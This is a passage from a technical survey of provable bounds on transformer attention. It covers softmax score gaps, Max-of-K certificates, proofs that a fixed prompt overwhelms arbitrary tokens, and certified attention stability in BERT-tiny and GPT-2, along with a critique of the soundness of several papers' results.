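If g is above 1, the guaranteed weight approaches 1 as the sequence gets longer. If g is exactly 1, it stays just above a half, and if g is below 1, it falls to zero, but more slowly than with a fixed gap. With g = 1.236, the average for one token step in Max-of-K, the guaranteed weight would be 0.65 at 4 positions, 0.68 at 20 and 0.84 at 1,000.

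The scaling also helped on a practical task, English-to-Vietnamese translation. When Chiang and Cholak trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, the scaling raised the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4. It made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had similar lengths.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a way to scale the queries that works for any positive gap. If the smallest gap is γ and the head must handle lengths up to N, multiplying the queries by ln(8N)/γ raises the smallest gap to ln(8N). By the gap inequality, the favoured position then gets more than 8/9 of the attention weight at every length up to N.

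In many constructions, the gap itself also shrinks as the sequence gets longer. A head may have to tell neighbouring positions apart by the value of i/n, for example, and these values move closer together as n grows. Yang and colleagues define γ(n) as the smallest gap between the highest score and any lower score, over all inputs of length n. They start from a transformer with hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring positions, and replace it with a softmax at temperature τ. The error after each layer is at most

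K·x·(n·e^(−γ(n)/τ) + x·e/τ)

Here K is a constant, x is the largest number in the input vectors or 1, whichever is larger, and e is the error from earlier layers. The first term accounts for attention to the wrong positions. Lowering the temperature shrinks this term but increases the second, because a sharper softmax magnifies existing errors.

Despite this conflict, Yang and colleagues prove that a suitable temperature always exists. Letting 1/τ grow in proportion to log(n·x/γ(n))/γ(n) is enough. If the gap and the input size are constant, this grows as log n. If the gap shrinks as 1/n and the inputs grow no faster than a power of n, multiplying the scores by a factor of about n·log n is enough. The constant in front grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the theorem is more useful for showing what transformers can compute than for certifying a deep model.

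Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, construct a head with rotary positions for copying strings of zeros and ones, and prove that its logit gap is large enough. They found that models such as GPT-5.5 often fail at this task on long or repetitive strings, and attribute the failure to matching similar stretches of text instead of tracking positions. Their alternative, 2D-RoPE, gives each token a row and a column number and starts a new row at each line break. The bit to copy is then in an earlier row at a fixed column offset, whatever the length of the string.

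In the construction, all tokens share the same query and the same key, so a score depends only on the relative position of two tokens. Each score is a sum of cosines, one for each rotation frequency. The sum is largest when every angle is a whole number of turns, and Wen and colleagues rotate the query so that this happens at the bit to copy. With randomly chosen frequencies, the angles are very unlikely to all line up again at a wrong position within the target length. The resulting gap gives the right bit more than half of the attention, which is enough for the right answer because the value vectors for 0 and 1 point in opposite directions and all other tokens have a value of zero.

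The theorem covers strings of up to ρ^(d/12) bits, where d is the dimension of the model's vectors and ρ limits the overall size of its weights. Longer strings require a larger ρ, so the gap grows. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) also adapts a hard-attention construction with rotary positions to softmax, but only up to a fixed maximum length.

### Chosen gaps and trained gaps

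In a construction, a person chooses a gap that suits the length and then sets the weights to produce it. In a trained model the weights come first, and a program has to find the smallest gap. Training on short lists gives little reason for that gap to be large enough for longer ones. Veličković and colleagues suggest that once the softmax is already sharp on the training inputs, the training signal for pushing rivals' scores down further may vanish. They also prove that the spread of the scores is at most

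2 × σ₁(Q) × σ₁(K) × (length of the query's input vector) × (length of the longest key's input vector)

where σ₁ is the largest singular value. If the input vectors keep the same length, a spread that grows with log n therefore requires ever larger weights, and they warn that forcing weights to be large encourages overfitting.

Wen and colleagues show how far trained weights can fall short of constructed ones. They prove that a two-layer transformer with ordinary RoPE can copy every binary string up to a length that grows almost as ρ². But the RoPE models they trained on strings of up to 100 bits failed on longer ones. One-layer models with 2D-RoPE, trained on the same lengths, still copied perfectly at more than 1,000 times the training length, but this was measured on sample strings and doesn't guarantee that they copy every string of that length.

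They also prove that, under certain assumptions, if the limit on the size of individual weights is high enough, the weights that minimise the training loss within that limit copy strings far longer than those in the training data. The theorem applies to an exact minimum, which an actual training run may not reach. A certificate computed from the trained weights would not depend on reaching that minimum.

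### Max-of-K models trained on longer lists

Gross and colleagues provide such certificates for longer lists. They trained 151 models for each of K = 5, 10 and 20, with the same 64 numbers, and ran their K = 4 proofs on them. The table gives mean accuracies for the cubic proof and for the minimum-gap proof, the faster proof with the exact EQKE that covers only lists in which every smaller number is at least some number of steps below the maximum.

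| K | Accuracy of the model | Cubic proof | Minimum-gap proof | Operations for the cubic proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.92% | 95.3% | 70.2% | 2^25 |
| 5 | 99.90% | 94.1% | 70.5% | 2^26 |
| 10 | 99.88% | 91.4% | 67.4% | 2^28 |
| 20 | 99.5% | 88.4% | 56.1% | 2^29 |

For K above 4, the accuracies in the second column are estimated from samples. Gross and colleagues estimate that running every input for K = 20 would take about 2^148 operations, while the cubic proof takes less than two minutes. The bounds loosen with length but remain informative at lengths far beyond those that can be tested exhaustively.

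The rows don't show how the guarantee for a single head changes with length, because each row describes different models. The inputs change too. In a random list of 20 numbers, the second-largest is usually much closer to the maximum than in a list of four, which makes the task harder for any proof that depends on that gap.

In about ((65 − g)/64)^K of all lists of length K, the maximum is at least g steps above every other number. By this rough estimate, the minimum-gap results for K = 4, 5, 10 and 20 mean that the proof needs distances of about 6.4, 5.3, 3.5 and 2.8 steps. If it had still needed 6.4 steps at K = 20, it would have certified about 17% of lists instead of 56.1%. The required distance fell even though the number of rivals rose from 3 to 19, so the models trained on longer lists probably have larger gaps per token step.

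The cubic results suggest the same thing. If the K = 20 models had the four-token models' average slope and copied tokens just as strongly, the maximum would get a weight of 0.69 against 18 copies of a number three steps lower. By the rough calculation used earlier for K = 4, the cubic proof's test would then fail. It would pass only if the repeated number were at least about four steps lower, so the proof would certify about 40% of lists, far below the actual 88.4%. Training on longer lists seems to have compensated for much of the erosion, as Chiang and Cholak's explanation would predict.

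Increasing the number of numbers the model handles also loosens the bounds. When Gross and colleagues trained models for K = 10 with 128 numbers instead of 64, the cubic bound fell from 91.4% to 88.2%, about as much as it fell when K doubled from 10 to 20. Measuring the effect of length alone would require a model that accepts lists of different lengths, so that the same weights could be certified at each length.

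## Bounds for a fixed prompt followed by arbitrary tokens

In the Max-of-K proofs, any token can appear at any position. Often, though, most of a language model's input is known text, such as a long document, and we want to bound how much the remaining tokens could change the output. A long input makes it harder to guarantee attention to one token, but a long known prompt can help here because it may leave little attention for the remaining tokens.

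*Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) presents an algorithm for inputs that consist of a known string, then a free string, then a known last token that serves as the query. The known string "overwhelms" the model if the model's answer is the same for every free string up to a chosen length, and the algorithm tries to prove that this is the case.

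The proof compares an upper bound, W, with the top token's lead over the runner-up. W limits how much any output logit can differ between two inputs that share the known tokens. The lead is measured by running the model on a single such input, with any free string. Switching to another free string can lower the top logit by at most W and raise any other by at most W, so the answer can't change if W is less than half the lead. Otherwise the algorithm returns "inconclusive", either because the free tokens can change the answer or because the bound is too loose.

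Each run covers free strings of one length. Covering all shorter strings would require repeating the test for each length and checking that the answer is always the same.

### The range of each attention score

The algorithm starts with layer normalisation because the tested model normalises in an unusual way. The standard version, which Ataei gives for GPT-2, rescales each token's vector using that vector's own mean and variance. Stambler and colleagues instead take the mean and variance of each coordinate across all positions in the sequence, so the free tokens also change the normalised vectors of the known tokens, including the query.

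To bound this effect, the algorithm finds the range of each coordinate's mean. The fixed tokens contribute a known amount, and each free token contributes a value between the smallest and largest entries for that coordinate in the embedding matrix. A similar calculation gives a range for the variance. Normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a factor and adds a shift, so these ranges bound the factors and shifts.

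Algorithm 4 in the paper then finds a minimum and a maximum attention score for every position. At a known position, including the last, only the factors and shifts can vary. At a free position, the algorithm also tries every token in the vocabulary and keeps the lowest and highest scores.

Rotary position embeddings add no uncertainty, because every position is known. The algorithm simply uses a different rotation for each key position.

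Each score is a sum of products of a query coordinate, a key coordinate and a fixed number. The algorithm takes the worst case for each product separately, so it can count the same coordinate at its maximum in one product and at its minimum in another. As in the three-token example, the resulting ranges are sound but allow for combinations of coordinate values that no input can produce.

### A cap on the free tokens' weight

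The free tokens get the most attention when their scores are as high as possible and the known tokens' scores are as low as possible. Their combined weight is therefore at most

F / (F + S)

where F is the sum of e^(maximum score) over the free positions, and S is the sum of e^(minimum score) over the known positions, including the last. If m free tokens score at most u and k known tokens score at least l, the cap is at most

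m / (m + k·e^(l−u))

This is the earlier inequality for repeated tokens, with the known tokens in place of the copies. The gap l − u can be negative because the known tokens can outweigh the arbitrary ones if there are enough of them.

Suppose that 10 free tokens score at most 1, and that 100 known tokens all score 0. Then F is 10e, or 27.2, and S is 100, so the free tokens get at most 0.21 of the attention, even if each outscores every known token. With 400 known tokens, the cap falls to 0.06.

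The cap is sensitive to extreme tokens. If one token in the vocabulary could score 6, a free string could contain it ten times, and the cap with 100 known tokens would rise to 0.98.

### From attention to the head's output

Lemma 4.12 turns these limits into a bound on how much any entry of the head's output can change. It adds three effects.

| Source of change | Bound |
|---|---|
| The known tokens gain or lose attention | 2 × the range of their total weight × the largest entry in their value vectors |
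| The free tokens contribute their own values | 2 × the cap on their weight × the largest entry in any value vector |
| Normalisation changes the known tokens' values | a limit on attention weight × the most the value matrix can magnify a change × the change in the normalised vectors |

To continue the example, suppose that the free tokens' scores and all entries of the value vectors lie between −1 and 1, and that normalisation is constant. With 100 known tokens, their total weight lies between 0.786 and 0.965. Changes in this weight add 0.36 to the bound and the free tokens' values add 0.43, so the head's output can change by at most 0.78.

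A more direct argument gives a tighter bound. When normalisation is constant, the known tokens split their share of the attention in the same proportions, so their average value is constant too. The free tokens can shift the output from this average only in proportion to their own weight. The change is therefore at most the cap times the spread of the values, or 0.214 × 2 = 0.43. The lemma's bound is almost twice as large because it counts the attention that the known tokens lose separately from the values that replace theirs.

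Suppose that changing every entry of the head's output by at most 1 changes any output logit by at most 20. The next table shows the lead that the top token needs, calculated from the lemma's bound.

| Known tokens | Cap on free weight | Change in head's output | Change in an output logit | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.214 | 0.78 | 15.7 | 31.4 |
| 400 | 0.064 | 0.24 | 4.7 | 9.5 |

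If the model prefers its top token by 15, the algorithm returns "inconclusive" for the shorter prompt and certifies the longer one.

The lemma has a gap when normalisation varies. Its bound on the known tokens' attention uses only their total weight, but a change in normalisation can alter their scores relative to each other. Attention could then move from one known token to another without changing the total, and the bound wouldn't account for this. Bounding each known token's weight separately would fix the problem. The problem doesn't arise when normalisation is constant, because the known tokens' weights then all rise or fall together.

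The printed formula also omits the value matrix from the term for the known tokens' attention, although the proof includes it. The version for constant normalisation, which Stambler and colleagues use in their experiments, has the same omission. Their certificates are therefore safe only if the code includes the matrix or if omitting it doesn't make the bound too small.

For a model with standard normalisation, one could avoid much of this looseness. Ataei proves that the exact worst case for one head is efficiently computable when each position has a list of possible tokens. For a free position, that list is the whole vocabulary. The calculation uses excesses in a similar way to the cubic proof. Given a guess for the worst-case output, a token's weighted excess is its value minus the guess, multiplied by e^score. Each free position takes the token with the largest weighted excess, and the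 guess is correct when the weighted excesses of these tokens and the known tokens add up to zero.

### The feed-forward network and the final bound

In the tested model, the attention heads and the feed-forward network take the same normalised embeddings as input, and the model adds their outputs to those embeddings. At the last position, the feed-forward network receives only the query token's vector, so the free tokens can affect it only through normalisation. Stambler and colleagues bound this effect by multiplying the largest possible change in the vector by the network's Lipschitz constant. The normalised embedding itself contributes the same largest change, not multiplied by the constant.

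The model concatenates the heads' outputs, so the largest bound for any one head applies to all of them. Adding the three contributions and multiplying by the Lipschitz constant of the unembedding matrix gives W.

With standard normalisation, the contributions of the feed-forward network and the embedding would not change, and the known tokens' scores would be exact. This model's normalisation therefore causes much of the difficulty of a proof for arbitrary tokens.

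### What the experiments certified

Stambler and colleagues did not test the algorithm for arbitrary tokens. Their experiments use a second algorithm, which assumes the free tokens are a known passage in an unknown order. Reordering the passage doesn't change any coordinate's mean or variance, so normalisation is constant and the free tokens can affect the output only through attention.

The remaining task is to find the orderings that give the free tokens the most and the least attention. A simple method picks the best token for each position independently, so it may use one token several times. A tighter method solves a linear program that can use each token only once in total but can split it between positions. Splitting gives no advantage in an assignment problem of this kind, so the program should find the total for a real ordering.

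The model has one layer and an embedding dimension of 512, and Stambler and colleagues trained it on news articles. The known strings were up to 500 tokens long and consisted of random characters, news sentences, or repetitions of "what is it". The free tokens came from a 24-word passage of either *Hamlet* or *The Old Man and the Sea*, and the last token was a question mark.

For short prompts, W hardly changed with length. It dropped sharply at around 180 tokens and again at around 350, but it fell steadily only for the repeated phrase. Stambler and colleagues mark the certified cases on plots but don't list their lengths. The tests of longer outputs start from certified prompts of roughly 480 tokens in total.

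In those tests, they added each generated token to the known part and ran the algorithm again. With the *Hamlet* passage after random characters or the repeated phrase, the proof still held after about a dozen tokens. With the Hemingway passage or the news sentences, it failed after a few.

These certificates prove that the order of 24 words doesn't affect the next token, though different words still might. Even so, 24 different words have about 6 × 10²³ orderings, far too many to test. Stambler and colleagues report that running time and memory grow with the square of the known length and the cube of the free length, ignoring logarithmic factors.

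They also prove a result for very long prompts that repeat a single token, in a model without position embeddings. If the free tokens' share of the input shrinks to zero, the output becomes fixed, provided the model has a clear top answer when the input contains only the repeated token. For models with several layers, they could multiply Lipschitz constants, but they expect the bounds to be too loose to be useful. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) multiplies these constants to bound the effect of padding (extra tokens that carry no information) and acknowledges that the result need not be tight.

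### Attention that can't move and attention on the right token

The Max-of-K certificates use score bounds to show that one particular token gets enough attention. Stambler and colleagues use the same kind of bound to show that a group of tokens gets too little attention to matter. Their argument doesn't depend on which known token the head attends to, or on whether that token is relevant.

A Max-of-K proof also has to show that the model's answer is correct. The overwhelming proof shows only that the model's answer on one input stays the same for every free string, and that answer could be wrong for all of them.

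Insensitivity to the free tokens is good only if those tokens should not matter. Padding should not matter, and *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) proves that it has little effect if there are few padding tokens or if they score far enough below the informative ones.

When the correct answer depends on the free tokens, the same proof shows that the model fails. Suppose a model has to decide whether a string of bits, some of them free, contains an even number of ones. Half of the free strings make the right answer "even" and half make it "odd", so a model that always gives the same answer is wrong on half of them. Order can matter too. In the paper's programming example, swapping two lines makes the code use a variable before defining it, and a model that ignores order can't detect the mistake.

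Stambler and colleagues suggest using such proofs in safety evaluations, to find inputs that make a model ignore part of its instructions. A proof could also show that prompt engineering cannot work in a particular case. If the instructions are the free string and the data overwhelms the model, no instructions of that length can change its answer.

Long instructions can similarly leave a question with little influence on the model's output. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider N questions with the same length and last token but different answers, each longer than its question. They prove that if the same, sufficiently long prompt precedes each question, the model's average loss on the N questions is at least about ln N. For ten questions, this is the loss from giving each right answer a probability of 10%.

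*Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez et al., 2025) shows that overwhelming strings are unavoidable for a large class of models. The theorem covers transformers of any depth in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, provided the position encodings are bounded. If such a model learns to continue an infinite sequence with at least some fixed margin of confidence, every long enough opening of that sequence overwhelms the model. A certificate would add the required length for a particular model, which the theorem doesn't give.

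Pasten and colleagues also tested language models on 100 Python functions, each with and without a syntax error. The two versions differed by one token, and the model had to say whether the code would compile. Llama 3 8B gave different answers in 21% of the pairs. Microsoft's phi-4 always gave the same answer to both versions, so it was wrong about one version in every pair. These results don't prove that the prompts overwhelmed the models, because the experiment tried only one change per function.

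## Certified attention in BERT-tiny and GPT-2 for small perturbations

Every guarantee so far concerns a small model that researchers trained for the purpose. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a general language model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The Max-of-K method of tabulating the score of every pair of tokens doesn't work for GPT-2 small. Researchers have instead tried to prove that a head keeps attending to the same position when the vectors of a particular prompt change slightly.

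### Why a token table fails for GPT-2

The main obstacle to using EQKE for GPT-2 is that its entries would not determine the attention scores. The table would have 2.5 billion entries for each head, but a modern graphics processor could compute them all in seconds, because the head dimension is 64 and each entry therefore takes only 64 multiplications.

Before each attention layer, GPT-2 normalises the vector at every position, which includes dividing it by its standard deviation σ. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, work out what this does to the scores in the first layer. Let e be a token's embedding and p a position's embedding, with the subscript q for the query and k for the key. W is the product of the query matrix and the transposed key matrix, and b is a fixed vector that comes from the query bias. Before division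 by √64, the score is exactly

(e_q W e_kᵀ + e_q W p_kᵀ + p_q W e_kᵀ + p_q W p_kᵀ) / (σ_q σ_k) + (b e_kᵀ + b p_kᵀ) / σ_k

The numerator of the first term is the token table, but its divisor σ_k, the standard deviation of e_k + p_k, depends on the key's token and position together. Suppose the right token has a numerator of 6 and a rival has 5, with everything else equal. If both have a σ_k of 1, the right token leads by 1. If the rival is at a position where its σ_k is 0.8, its term rises to 5/0.8 = 6.25 and it takes the lead. This matters in practice, since Kamoda and colleagues attribute the high attention on the first position to the normalisation.

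The token term is still useful as a description. In two of the first-layer heads, it shows that the word piece "iens" has its strongest match with " sap", which completes "sapiens". For a proof, one could extend the table to every combination of token and position. With 1,024 positions, it would have about a million times as many entries, which would be a large but possible computation.

The problem may have easier workarounds. In *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, Gibson (2025) finds that the position embeddings vary only moderately in size after the first 100 positions, so a proof might need only a small allowance for σ beyond that point. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* splits the exponentiated score into one factor for position and one for content, but this split can be exact only if σ doesn't mix the two. Kamoda and colleagues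 mention work that removes layer normalisation from the model, which would make first-layer scores sums of fixed table entries again.

Even then, the token table would not capture what some heads do. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identifies "duplicate-token heads" in GPT-2 small. In a sentence such as "When Anna and Paul went to the shop, Paul gave a book to", these heads are active at the second "Paul" and attend mainly to the first. The query position is also one of the keys, so the two copies of "Paul" compete for attention. Both have the same entry in the token table, so only position can separate them.

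For the 132 heads after the first layer, no table of this kind exists, because their inputs already mix information from several positions.

### The score margin inside a small box

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* avoids tables by starting from one prompt. It takes the vectors that enter the first layer and lets every coordinate of every token's vector change independently by at most ε, the radius. These possible inputs form a box around the original. For a given query, the paper aims to prove that the position with the most attention on the original input still has the most everywhere in the box.

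If a query and a key both change linearly with the input, their score is a quadratic function of the changes. Write each coordinate's change as ε·α, with α between −1 and 1. The score margin is a rival's score minus the top target's, so it is a logit gap with the sign reversed:

margin = c + the sum of a_k α_k + the sum of H_kl α_k α_l

Here c is the margin on the original prompt, which is negative. The coefficients a_k are proportional to ε, and the coefficients H_kl are proportional to ε². Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so if the margin is negative for every rival throughout the box, the top target stays the same.

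Finding the exact maximum of the margin can be very hard. Ataei proves that finding the worst case for a head's output is NP-hard when the query and a key both vary in boxes, even with only two tokens, so there is probably no efficient method that works for every head. Lemma 1 of *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* settles for an upper bound, which takes the largest value of each term separately:

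margin ≤ c + the sum of |a_k| + the sum of max(0, H_kk) + the sum of 2|H_kl| over pairs k < l

A squared variable lies between 0 and 1, so a square with a negative coefficient adds at most 0. An invented example of a margin is −1.5 + 0.4α₁ − 0.3α₂ + 0.2α₁² − 0.1α₂² + 0.3α₁α₂.

| Term | Largest value | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −1.5 | everywhere |
| 0.4α₁ | 0.4 | α₁ = 1 |
| −0.3α₂ | 0.3 | α₂ = −1 |
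| 0.2α₁² | 0.2 | α₁ = 1 or −1 |
| −0.1α₂² | 0 | α₂ = 0 |
| 0.3α₁α₂ | 0.3 | both 1 or both −1 |

The total is −0.3, so the rival can't overtake the target. The true maximum is −0.9, at α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0. The bound is higher because it combines values of α₂ that can't occur together. If the original margin were −0.8 instead of −1.5, the bound would be +0.4 and the test would fail, although the true maximum would be −0.2. Halving the radius would then make the test pass, because the linear terms would add at most 0.35 and the quadratic terms 0.125, for a bound of about −0.33.

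For small radii, the linear terms dominate, and their bound is exact because one can choose the sign of every α to maximize them. This probably explains why the lemma works well in the first layer. On a small synthetic model, the bound came within 0.5% of the largest margin found by an intensive search.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses a related test to build attention layers whose correct verdict is known in advance. It bounds the length of each token vector's change by ε√d, where d is the number of coordinates, and gives a condition on the original score gaps under which every query keeps its top target.

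GPT-2 normalises the vectors before computing queries and keys, so the scores are no longer quadratic in the input. To account for this, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* adds a bound on the non-quadratic part to the margin. However, an appendix describes the GPT-2 tests as certifying attention after the normalisation, so it is unclear whether the box surrounds the embeddings or the normalised vectors. The same radius can allow quite different perturbations in the two cases.

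### Using the fact that the weights sum to 1

A stable top target is a weak guarantee, since a head could keep the same target while the weight on it dropped from 0.9 to 0.3. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* therefore also bounds "evidence mass", the combined weight on a chosen set of positions. It first finds lower and upper limits for each weight. The mass on the chosen positions is at least the sum of their lower limits. Because all the weights sum to 1, it is also at least 1 minus the sum of the other positions' upper limits. The bound is the larger of these two numbers.

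The paper illustrates the sum condition with three weights, the first between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third between 0.2 and 0.4. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to both be 0.5, so they don't prove that the first stays larger. But since the weights must sum to 1, the third would then be 0, below its lower limit. With the sum condition, the second weight is at least 0.2 below the first.

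This example is extreme because the three lower limits add up to 1, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Exact limits calculated from score intervals would never look like this, because an exact upper limit of 0.7 would mean that some scores produce a weight of 0.7, which leaves only 0.3 for the other two.

In a more realistic case, tokens A and B have scores between 1 and 2, and their rival C has a score between 0 and 1. A's weight is lowest, at 0.21, when A and C score 1 and B scores 2. B has the same lower limit, so adding the separate limits guarantees A and B a combined weight of only 0.42. C's weight is highest, at one third, when all three score 1, so A and B together always have at least two thirds. The separate limits add up to less because each is calculated with the other token of the pair at its highest score, and the attention that token takes still counts towards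 the total.

With a single chosen position, the sum condition does not tighten exact limits of this kind, because the lower limit is already computed with every other score at its worst value. The broader BERT-tiny and GPT-2 tests of evidence mass are of this type. They check whether the original top target keeps a weight of at least 0.2, compared with 0.125 under uniform attention over eight tokens.

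### Two duplicate-token heads

The most concrete application in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* concerns heads 0.1 and 0.10 (layer 0, heads 1 and 10), which earlier work had labelled duplicate-token heads. According to *Interpretability in the Wild*, such heads signal that a name has occurred twice, and later heads use this signal to shift attention from the repeated name to the other one.

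The researchers wrote 60 prompts with a repeated name and tested whether each head's top target at the name's second occurrence was provably stable. They included two other first-layer heads for comparison.

| Head | Attends most to the first occurrence on the original prompt | Certified at 0.0005 | At 0.001 | At 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (labelled) | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.1 (labelled) | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
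| 0.5 | 59 of 60 | 58% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 31 of 60 | 47% | 7% | 0% |

At a radius of 0.0005, head 0.10 passes on every prompt and head 0.1 passes on one. According to the paper, looking at single inputs would not reveal this difference. But part of it is visible without a certificate, because head 0.1 attends most to the first occurrence on only 36 of the 60 original prompts. Even among those 36, it passes on less than 3%.

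The failures could also come from a loose bound, and the paper reports no attack on these two heads that would show whether they do. A broader test on GPT-2's first layer suggests that most of the failures are real. There the method certified 70.2% of top targets at a radius of 0.001, and a search for counterexamples found none for 72.7%, so a loose bound can explain only a few of that test's failures.

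The researchers also certify groups of heads by requiring every head in the group to pass. The two heads labelled as duplicate-token heads pass together on one of the 60 prompts. Heads 0.3 and 0.4 pass together on all 60 at a radius of 0.001, and on 54 at 0.002. But neither has the duplicate-token label, and a head's stable target may not be the earlier name. For example, a head that always attended to the first word of the sentence would pass this test easily.

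A small experiment in the same paper shows that the more stable head can even be the less useful one. The researchers trained a model with 1,218 parameters to find a marked token. At a radius of 0.02, 97% of top targets were certifiably stable in one head and 72% in the other. Removing either head left accuracy on ordinary inputs at 100%. Under attack, accuracy stayed at 100% with only the less stable head but fell to 90% with only the more stable one. The researchers conclude that the more stable head was inert and the other tracked the content of the input. This is doubtful because the supposedly inert head gave the marked token more attention on ordinary inputs, 0.38 compared with 0.26.

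### Comparison with other bounding methods

The simplest alternative is interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces numbers in the calculation with ranges. CROWN, a widely used verifier, bounds each operation between two linear functions. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* uses constrained polynomial zonotopes (CPZs), which describe a set of vectors by polynomials in shared variables. Because two scores share these variables, any change common to both cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

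To estimate how much a perfect method could certify, the researchers search the box for a change of top target, first by trying random points and then by following gradients. The share of cases in which they find no change is an upper estimate of the truly stable share. The table gives percentages of stable top targets.

| Model and layer | Radius | CPZ | IBP | CROWN | Search found no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
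| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5 | 3.8 | 51.2 | 95.0 |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2 | 52.3 | 43.5 | 72.7 |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 small, third layer | 0.001 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 4.2 | 62.5 |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1 | 10.7 | 0.8 | 90.9 |

BERT-tiny is a two-layer model with 4.4 million parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned to classify sentence sentiment. GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters. If the method's certificates for GPT-2 medium are sound, between 41.1% and 90.9% of top targets are stable at a radius of 0.0005, which leaves about half of all cases undecided. Doubling the radius to 0.001 widens the range to 13.5% to 83.1%. These figures come from only three short texts, each of which took about 45 minutes.

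CROWN does worse than plain intervals on GPT-2 because it bounds each head dimension's product separately, so positive and negative contributions from the 64 dimensions can't cancel. The interval method in this comparison multiplies the query and key matrices first, which lets these contributions cancel before it takes absolute values. Cancellation also caused problems in the low-rank proofs for Max-of-K.

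Some of the other results can't be right as they stand. A sound method can't certify more cases than those where a search finds no counterexample. For evidence mass in GPT-2's first layer at a radius of 0.001, the method certifies 95.4% of cases, but the search found no counterexample in only 89.0%. At 0.005 the figures are 85.4% and 44.8%. If both refer to the same 480 cases and the same box, at least 194 of the certificates at the larger radius are false. The paper explains that the search finds perturbations that disrupt evidence mass where the method certifies that it is preserved, but any such certificate is false by definition. The paper reports no unsound results, but that count covers only its tests of model outputs. The certified ranges for the entropy of the attention weights are also slightly narrower than the ranges the search found. The top-target results for the same layer,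 which don't use limits on the weights, show no such conflict.

### No change of word fits in the box

The radii are very small compared with the distances between tokens. In BERT-tiny, the closest two token embeddings in the vocabulary are 0.030 apart, measured as the largest difference in any coordinate, and a typical token is 0.106 from its nearest neighbour. Radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3–7% of the smallest distance, so replacing any word with another would move the embedding outside the box. The paper gives no such comparison for GPT-2, so these percentages may not apply to the duplicate-token test.

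A certificate for such a box rules out changes by an attacker who can edit the vectors directly, but ordinary users can only change the text. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) found that GPT-2 changed its predicted next token for 21% of paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym. Stability in a small box gives no reason to expect stability under these substitutions.

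*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* also tests a larger region, built around five paraphrases of a sentence. In BERT-tiny's first layer, it certifies 43–57% of top targets for one head and 0–57% for the other, depending on the sentence. This region includes changes of wording, but the only actual sentences it is designed to cover are the five paraphrases, and running the model on each would give exact results for them. Almost every other point in the region is a blend of vectors that no text produces.

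For first-layer heads, one could certify real substitutions directly. Ataei's exact method for lists of possible tokens applies because each normalised vector in that layer depends only on its own token and position. Proving that the top target is stable is even simpler. If the query token is fixed, a program can compare the lowest score at the target with the highest score that any listed token reaches at each rival position. Ten candidates at each of eight positions give 100 million texts, but the program needs only 80 scores for each possible query token.

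### Estimated remainders after the first layer

To certify a head in the second layer, a proof must account for every vector the first layer can produce from the box. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* approximates the layers below the head by a linear function. It computes the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. For eight tokens with 768 coordinates each, the Jacobian has 6,144 columns. The method keeps the 128 largest and adds the others to an error term called the remainder.

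The remainder also has to cover the difference between the linear function and the real network. This requires knowing the largest change in the Jacobian anywhere in the box, which the researchers estimate by computing the Jacobian at 30 sampled points. They enlarge the estimate to allow for variation between the samples, and apply a safety factor of 1.5 or 2 in some tests.

The largest of 30 samples can't exceed the true maximum and will usually be below it, and there is no proof that the enlargement makes up the difference. Beyond the first layer, "certified" therefore means that the top target is stable if the estimate is large enough. This is useful evidence, but unlike the Max-of-K certificates, it isn't a proof, and the 41.1% for GPT-2 medium depends on the same condition.

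In a related test, the researchers tried to certify that GPT-2's predicted next token stays the same, using a sampled estimate of how far the model's final vector can move. With a safety factor of 1.5, two of the certificates were false, since an attack inside the box changed the prediction. Raising the factor to 2 reduced the share of predictions certified at a radius of 0.002 from 54% to 40%, and the researchers found no further counterexamples in 450 tests on GPT-2 and BERT-tiny. But they chose the new factor after seeing the failures, and the 450 tests include the prompts where those failures occurred.

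The remainder has a proven upper bound, obtained by multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants. For the last layer of a four-layer synthetic model, at a radius of 0.01, this bound is 249, while the sampled estimate is 0.22. The true remainder could lie anywhere between the two, so the small ratio doesn't show that the estimate is safe, as the paper takes it to. Using the proven bound would make the results sound, but probably so loose that almost nothing would pass.

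Work on image classifiers shows that samples can be misleading. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for small subnetworks that reproduce a model's output. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5–46.5% of the subnetworks they accepted using sampled inputs matched the model throughout a small region around those inputs. These figures don't carry over directly because the networks had no attention heads and the sampling tested the final property instead of a remainder.

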